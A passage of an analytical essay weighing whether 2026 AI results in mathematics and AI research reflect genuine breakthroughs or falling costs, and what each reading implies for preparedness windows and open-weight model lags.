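All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved. The average success rate was about 7%, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in ten out of ten attempts at Problems 74 and 126, which would have been almost impossible if every problem had been equally hard. It could solve these two reliably. For most of the others, the evaluators still have only a lower limit on the cost of a solution.

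The solutions to these two problems don't look like lucky guesses either, because the model appears to have reached each answer in several ways. On Adamczewski and Bloom's first inspection, the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of Problem 126.

The four other models each tried both problems once and failed. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better on the same budget, but the cost of a solution may have fallen only modestly. These eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and at that rate, with attempts at $300 each, a solution would cost about $1,000 on average. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to these problems cost $160 to $210 on average, so a fall of only five- or sixfold would explain the results.

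### OpenAI's ten problems

OpenAI's August results look extremely cheap because the company counted only the cost of its successes. It gave $2,000 as the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", an average of $200 for each of the ten. Willison read the $2,000 as the cost of each problem.

OpenAI calculated the figure using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although it used an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra's prices made their own runs almost twice as expensive, which would bring the cost of the ten solutions to nearly $4,000. The figure also covers only finding the solutions, not the model's later work helping people prepare the manuscripts and translating the arguments into Lean.

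The ten results include the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answers a central question in group theory, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain infinite groups. OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments itself. The $200 cost is close to the $230 for the two successes in the Erdős benchmark. If OpenAI's failure rate was also similar, finding the ten results cost about $100,000, including failed attempts. That is still a modest sum for ten questions on which mathematicians had been stuck for at least a decade.

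The low cost of these solutions makes a breakthrough plausible but doesn't prove one. Many university groups could have paid $20,000, 100 times the average cost of OpenAI's solutions, to try one of these problems with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If several had tried and failed, that would be good reason to think the new model had an ability the older one lacked, but if nobody tried, the lack of earlier solutions is little evidence of what the older model could do.

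### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed roughly how many problems its model had attempted, about 4,000 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

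On average, a result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The Erdős benchmark's $10,000 falls within this range.

Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, the easiest kind of result to explain by search, since a program can often generate candidates and test them. Most of the rest were general proofs, for which a search needs some way to recognise a promising line of argument. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days.

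The release also sharply increased the number of solved problems on the Erdős benchmark. By October 29, AI systems and people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI's own attempts had solved five. If OpenAI spent its usual three hours on each of these problems, a larger budget does not explain the difference. The difference may partly be because Epoch AI's models had to produce the Lean proof within the same $300. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the disproof relied on.

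The most important result in the release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros on the centre line of a vertical strip, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

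OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The 199-page paper introduces a new way of sieving numbers, and its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. One commentator described its originality as "nothing much". On that view, the model found a combination that people had missed, and more computing could have helped by letting it try more combinations.

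Tao had made a similar criticism of AI's earlier Erdős solutions. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, he compares the AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without understanding it deeply. He also expects "big mathematics", his term for large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

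AI has begun to make proofs abundant. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the new proofs, which takes longer than producing them. The supply of proofs is also still limited, since OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems in its October run.

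### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had been training the model that solved Navier–Stokes for only four days when the effort began on September 1. According to OpenAI, its researchers assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium Prize Problems and several easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid's motion can break down even without an outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to combine the best ideas from different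 groups and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such ideas.

People chose which problem to concentrate on and organised the exchange of ideas, while the agents produced the argument. The result was a disproof, showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed smoothly can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

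The Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost $6.5 million at public prices, in line with the "millions of dollars" that Axios reported, and the tokens for the other problems another $8.5 million. A buyer who wanted only the Navier–Stokes proof could ignore most of the $8.5 million, but one who wanted any Millennium problem solved would have had to pay the full $15 million, since nobody knew in advance which attempt would succeed.

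The Euler solution was probably far cheaper. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would use at most 880,000 agent-hours, so the Navier–Stokes agents averaged at least 148,000 tokens an hour each. At that rate, the Euler agents' 5,000 hours would have cost about $37,000. A university may therefore have been able to fund the Euler solution, and the much larger sum was spent on Navier–Stokes, the harder problem, once the agents had that solution to build on.

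The dispute over credit affects what the money bought. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a different version of the Euler problem, one with an outside force, and Quanta Magazine reports that they announced it 12 hours before OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method for Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

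OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. If the plan reached the model in a way like this, the $6.5 million was the cost of completing a human plan. If the agents devised the plan themselves, the case for a new ability is stronger.

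The proof needed 10,000 agents, which is close to the limit of what anyone would pay for, and this supports the cost-reduction reading. But the researchers began only after the new model had done far better than its predecessors in tests, which supports the breakthrough reading. The Euler solution also gave the agents a better starting point, making the effects of the new model and the larger budget even harder to separate.

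### 3SUM

In October, AI refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, a standard assumption of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis held that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), reduces the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it.

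The new method saves no time in practice. If the two methods differ only in the exponent, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new one was twice as fast. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. It is also hard to place on a price trend, because earlier failures to beat n² had convinced many people that no faster method existed. Few researchers will pay for a serious attempt at a problem they expect to be impossible, so a long period without a solution is weak evidence about what solving it would cost.

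### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's letter about the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is the best evidence that AI supplied new ideas. Alpöge writes that the division of labour between him and Claude changed during the work. He had them combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

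Alpöge gives one example out of tens. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis that replaces whole numbers with functions. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Mathematicians normally find multiplicity by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

The idea of replacing multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts came from the simplified setting. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which grows without limit as the sum does. Alpöge expected this line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

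This is a reconstruction of how a supporter of the cost-reduction reading could answer. A model that generates many ideas and discards those that fail will be left with a few that look inspired. Alpöge describes the ones that worked, and a reader can't tell how many others Claude tried. Vast computing would also explain how a proof could fill 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the result and the computers to pursue it.

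The length of the Lean proof only weakly supports this answer. Writing out its 17 million lines once, at an assumed 20 tokens a line, would take 340 million tokens and cost $17,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes agents used nearly 400 times as many tokens. Drafts, failed arguments and reasoning could have made the Riemann total many times larger, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing it used. Much of the length may also come from theorems that the Lean library lacked, as with the 18-page Erdős disproof.

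The proof looks more like the result of a series of steps than a single leap. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that by early September an unreleased version of Claude had already made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result of October 6 and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. OpenAI paid for and published one of the steps towards the proof, so Anthropic did not pay for all of them.

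Alpöge's account is still evidence against the proof having come from search alone. Computing can test many chain lengths once someone has thought of using a chain, but there was a reason for choosing √X, because each lift was meant to stand in for one unit of multiplicity. This suggests that the proof needed both new ideas from the model and an expert who knew where to direct it. It remains unclear whether an earlier model with a larger budget would have had the same ideas.

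### Figures that would settle each case

Different information is missing for each result, and some of it would be cheap to get.

| Result | Missing figure or test | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| RSA records | Processor-hours used, and programmers' hours saved | Whether the whole gain came from cheaper labour and spare machines |
| Elliptic curve ranks | A search with the same technique and computing, but without AI | Whether AI improved the search or only made it easier to run |
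| Cryptographic weaknesses | An older model's findings for $100,000 | Whether the newer model found kinds of weakness that the older one missed |
| First Proof, Problem 5 | About 30 separate ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answers, for the $313 that ProofCouncil spent | Whether more attempts are enough, or the harness matters |
| Erdős Problem 74 | 100 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at $300 each | Whether the older model's price was near $1,000 or above $10,000 |
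| OpenAI's ten problems | The number of problems tried, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results with $20,000 for each of the ten | The real price per solution, and whether the older model could reach it |
| October release | Spending on the failures, and the August model's results on the same 4,000 problems | How much of the gain came from a better model |
| Navier–Stokes | GPT-6 Astra's result with 130 billion tokens and the Euler solution | Whether the new model was necessary |
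| 3SUM | Tokens used, failed approaches, and an older model's result on the same budget | Whether earlier models lacked the idea or nobody had paid them to look |
| Riemann hypothesis | Total tokens, the full prompts, and the September version of Claude's result with the same help | Whether the decisive ideas were new to the November model |

The Erdős test would cost at most $30,000, and anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could run it. The Navier–Stokes test would cost about $6.5 million, and a failure would not show whether $65 million would have been enough. For results from unreleased models, only OpenAI and Anthropic have the records of failed attempts and the earlier model versions needed for a comparison.

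## Whether many cheap AI researchers can replace better ones

AI companies now use AI to help build its successors, so the question about theorems also applies to AI research. Can many cheap AI researchers do the work of better ones? If they can, making today's models cheaper to run would be enough to speed up research. If they can't, the pace will depend on how quickly AI learns to do the work that they can't do. The answer matters more for forecasts than any single theorem, because faster research would also bring forward most later achievements.

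Economic models of research usually measure researchers on a single scale, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do.

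### Capability and efficiency

In the model, α stands for capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, and ν for efficiency, its output on them per unit of inference compute. A company with an amount Z of inference compute therefore has AI labour of

X = ν · Z

measured as the number of human researchers who would do as much. It also has L human researchers, who can do any task. The company assigns people and compute to tasks in whatever way produces the most research.

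Progress on one task can't fully make up for a lack of progress on another. A laboratory that can write training code instantly still has to decide what to train. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. When σ is zero, no replacement is possible, and the scarcest task limits total output. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI.

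If AI labour is more plentiful on AI's share of the tasks than people are on the rest, the company's total research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Otherwise, people also help with the tasks AI can do, and capacity is L + X. The table applies these formulas to an invented laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. Each result is the number of researchers who would produce as much as the laboratory.

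| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers | AI labour worth 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 207,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 959,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises capacity by only about a third, because people still have to do the other half. Even unlimited AI labour would raise it only to about 5,900. The general ceiling is

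L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

More capability doesn't help much either if AI labour is scarce. If AI labour is worth 10,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Capacity can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which is worth 11,000 researchers.

### When progress sustains itself

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating even if the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. It sustains itself because better AI does more research, which leads to still better AI.

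The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli writes the growth rate of AI technology as

g_A = δ · R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up only if better technology raises R^λ by more than it raises A^β.

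An explosion depends on two rates of return. Efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling on research capacity doubles for the same increase in input. Both must be above one, so that each doubling of research produces more than enough research capacity for the next. If r_E is below one, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly. If r_C is below one, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress.

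Nobody can observe λ or β directly. But over a period of steady growth, research input is growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, so its growth rate can stand in for both. The returns then become

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth rate of efficiency | 0.92 |
| g_R | Growth rate of research input, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies | 0.86 |
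| g_h | Growth rate of METR's 50% time horizon since 2023 | 1.93 |
| s | Share of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, not more training compute | 0.46 |
| k | How quickly the work left for people shrinks as the horizon grows | 1.31 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 |

The growth rates are yearly and use natural logarithms. Efficiency therefore grows 2.5-fold a year, staff 2.4-fold and the time horizon 6.9-fold. With these values,

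r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

The rounded inputs shown here actually give 3.47 for r_C, and Tadepalli's unrounded ones give 3.45. Both conditions hold, but efficiency only just passes.

### How the inputs were estimated

Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from open-model prices. The rest is split equally among three estimates of how fast training methods improve. One of these counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, and its rate is just 0.09. Efficiency returns would be 1.36 using the price data alone and 0.78 using the average of the three training estimates, so whether the model predicts an explosion depends on how much weight each kind of evidence gets.

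Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of every AI research task and whether AI can do it. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. To estimate how human working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, Tadepalli fits a curve in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people.

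To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws.

An explosion occurred in 49% of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. The variation with efficiency growth is more informative. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

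### Better work counted as cheaper work

Efficiency in this model includes quality as well as cost. Tadepalli assumes that the two are interchangeable within a task, so an AI that does a task outstandingly well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. A new AI that writes better code for the same money therefore counts as more efficient but not more capable. This would hold even for an AI that chose research directions better than any human.

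According to Tadepalli, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson distinguished capability from efficiency differently in 2025. They count an AI as more capable when it learns new tasks or gets better at tasks it could already attempt. They use "efficiency" only for reaching the same level with less compute.

Suppose an old model chooses experiments badly and its successor chooses them well. Eth and Davidson would call this a gain in capability, and Tadepalli would call it a gain in efficiency. Under either label, it is a cost reduction if the old model could have chosen equally well with, say, a thousand times the compute, and a breakthrough otherwise.

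The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck therefore doesn't mean that only cheaper AI matters. The data also cover less than the definition does, because they mostly track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They capture improvements in quality only if quality and cost are interchangeable. Tadepalli's objection about the students and Radford applies here too, since some single tasks may be too hard for any number of weak researchers. Tadepalli accepts this but finds interchangeability easier to defend for one task than for research as a whole.

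### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Several companies have reported how much AI speeds up their own research, but the most detailed outside assessment is METR's of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. Their public report focuses on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

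Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

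Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Someone looking only at the public models could infer that pattern.

These scores measure how well models do on clearly specified tasks, not how much work they do per unit of compute. They are probably better evidence of capability than of price, but they can't separate Tadepalli's two margins, because doing the same task better counts as efficiency. They also don't show a software intelligence explosion, which requires progress to accelerate without more hardware or staff.

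### How much extra labour a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only methods sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increased, it must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the true figure is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

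Cotra compares a tenfold gain of this kind to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired. If so, a larger number of ordinary researchers can't replace faster ones. But the tenfold figure comes from assumed equations, and the staff estimates are only rough support for it.

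The extra labour also makes Tadepalli's ratios harder to update. The ratios use staff growth as the measure of research input, which is reasonable only while AI does a small share of the research. If AI now does much more, input has grown faster than staff numbers, and dividing the new, faster progress by the old 0.86 would overstate the returns.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links:

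- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a surprisingly large amount of labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** The evidence strengthens this link only slightly. It counts against the view that labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
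- **More research produces better AI.** This link looks a little stronger, because non-AI factors probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way".

### Google DeepMind and the AI Futures Project

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

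In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true, though they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The 88% figure is the closest of these to Tadepalli's capability margin, since it suggests that AI could complete only about one change in eight alone. But a code change differs from a research task, and neither statement includes the cost of AI's work.

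The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. A probability that low corresponds to more than 4.6 bits of surprise.

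All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Some of their methods correspond to one of Tadepalli's margins. One method extends the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated, a measure close to capability, and gives late 2027. Another extends the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. Tadepalli would count better taste as efficiency, and acknowledges that the October model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. The new forecasts don't independently confirm METR's findings,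 because those findings influenced them more than any other evidence did.

### Objections to the model

Tadepalli's simulation draws its six inputs independently, although better algorithms would probably raise both efficiency and the time horizon. This assumption has a limited effect on the result. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. If those two shares stay the same, both conditions hold together in 41% to 56% of draws, however they are related.

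The assumed distribution of task lengths is a more serious weakness. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. If the estimate includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all (the bottom of Tadepalli's range for σ), capability returns fall to about 0.5 and the condition fails.

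The model also assumes a sharp cut-off that actual AI performance lacks, as GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length showed. METR's tasks are tidier than most research, with an average of about three of the 16 kinds of messiness that METR scores, such as unclear scope. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the time horizon overstates the growth in capability. Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its own research would be a more direct measure, but it has published only totals.

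Much smaller errors in the efficiency estimate could change the answer, because reducing it by about 6% would bring the returns from 1.07 down to one. Some training methods work better as training runs grow, and in an explosion the runs could not grow much. Davidson argues that estimates of efficiency growth should therefore be somewhat lower, though probably not by much.

The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is the compute researchers need for experiments to test their ideas. The model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers themselves. Published evidence on whether labour can replace experiments is mixed. Tadepalli cites a study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labour and compute were good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but not substitutes at all when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models. If experiment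 compute counts as a research input, total input grows at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns fall to 0.8.

A month after publishing the model, Tadepalli applied this objection to METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. The article uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

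labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With this formula, ten times as much labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, or ten times as fast if compute also increased tenfold. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

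## What each reading implies for preparedness

If AI is speeding up its own development, governments and companies have less time to prepare for dangerous abilities, and the two readings imply different ways to use that time. If new abilities are expensive at first, a few well-funded organisations will have each one before it spreads, and everyone else can prepare in the meantime. If an ability can be cheap from the start, most of the preparation has to happen before it appears.

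### The warning period

The warning period is the time between an ability first appearing in an expensive form and its becoming cheap enough for many people to use. If the price falls by the same proportion every year, it goes from c1 to a lower price c2 in

W = ln(c1/c2) / g

years, where g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price. The table assumes that an ability becomes widely affordable at $1,000.

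| First price | Falls 5-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 400-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.3 years | 3 years | 14 months |
| $10,000 | 17 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| $200 | none | none | none |

The price of a high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles fell unusually fast in 2025, and the last column is close to that fall.

How much an ability costs at first matters as much as how fast that cost falls. An ability that first cost millions of dollars, as the Navier–Stokes proof did, would take years to reach $1,000. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each, or perhaps $10,000 with failures included. If a dangerous ability first appeared at those prices, people would have a year's warning or none.

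Costs also may not fall at the steady rate, g, assumed in the table. If faster AI research doubled g, every period in the table would halve. A single cheap new model can also cause most of a fall in cost at once.

The warning also starts only when somebody pays for the expensive version and tells others about it. Anyone could have estimated the cost of the 2026 RSA records years in advance, but few abilities have a formula for predicting their cost. If nobody tries a task when it costs $1 million, the first sign that AI can do it may come when it costs $10,000.

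### Who gets an ability first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of falling training costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The first effect, called the access effect, is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The second is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders advance to new levels while others reach the levels those spenders had before.

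On this account, large developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and the abilities will then spread. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period". They want governments to use this period by requiring large developers to test their models and share what they find. These developers could also use their better models for defence, although some fields may favour attackers so much that a better model wouldn't help them defend.

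This argument holds even if abilities don't improve smoothly. Pilz and colleagues accept that a practical ability may emerge abruptly while a model's underlying performance rises steadily. The biggest spenders would still reach that ability first if it takes more computing than most people can afford. They might not be first to an ability that needs little computing. For example, the first AlphaFold, a specialised program, took about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3.

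It is less clear how long the leaders stay ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Extra computing reduces a model's prediction errors by less and less, so the gap between the two developers eventually narrows. With the paper's figures, the gap is widest a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train the best model.

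The paper calls the period when a few organisations have a large advantage a "governance window", because regulators can concentrate on those few. It also warns that these organisations could use the period to accumulate power. But models with similar prediction errors can still differ greatly in ability, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds for models that learn from data they generate themselves.

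### Adaptation buffers

Policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time lag between the best models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that governments can follow the best models by watching a handful of companies, because those models stay expensive. Keeping one fixed ability away from terrorists is much harder, because that ability gets cheaper every year and controls would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Toner thinks such controls would fail in the long run and severely restrict people's freedom in the meantime.

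The alternative is to build up defences before the ability spreads. Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, expanding disease monitoring and stockpiling protective equipment, while stressing that these are examples from a non-specialist.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising sooner that an ability is coming. Earlier recognition helps because, in Toner's scheme, the buffer starts with a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the ability. If prices fall tenfold a year, recognising an ability one year earlier gives defenders an extra year, the same as they would gain if the ability had cost ten times as much at first.

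Toner doesn't claim that this will be enough. The buffer might be too short, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The second possibility is the version of the breakthrough reading that is hardest to prepare for, since everyone with a copy would get the new ability at almost the same time. Toner also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which she is less confident society could adapt to.

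### How far open models trail

Price is only one barrier to misuse. A company that runs a closed model can monitor users, block requests and ban people, but it loses those controls once it publishes the weights. For many kinds of misuse, the time to prepare therefore ends when attackers can afford to run an open-weight model with the necessary ability.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more. The Decoder covers a study by Lyptus Research, and FutureSearch mentions a US government evaluation.

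| Source | What the test covered | Models or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Cybersecurity | 2026 | 5.7 months |
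| FutureSearch | US government evaluation | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the shortest of the 2026 estimates, may be too short. Epoch AI equates four months with a gap of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but at the recent trend of 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes almost seven months.

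An ability spreads widely only when it is both affordable and available without safeguards, so the buffer lasts until both conditions are met. For an ability that first costs $1 million, affordability would probably take longer, because the price would need years to fall far enough. For one that is cheap from the start, the buffer is only the open-weight lag, which is estimated at well under a year. Training the staff of thousands of water and power companies could easily take longer than that.

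Open models can also lower the price when they arrive. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could produce working software exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

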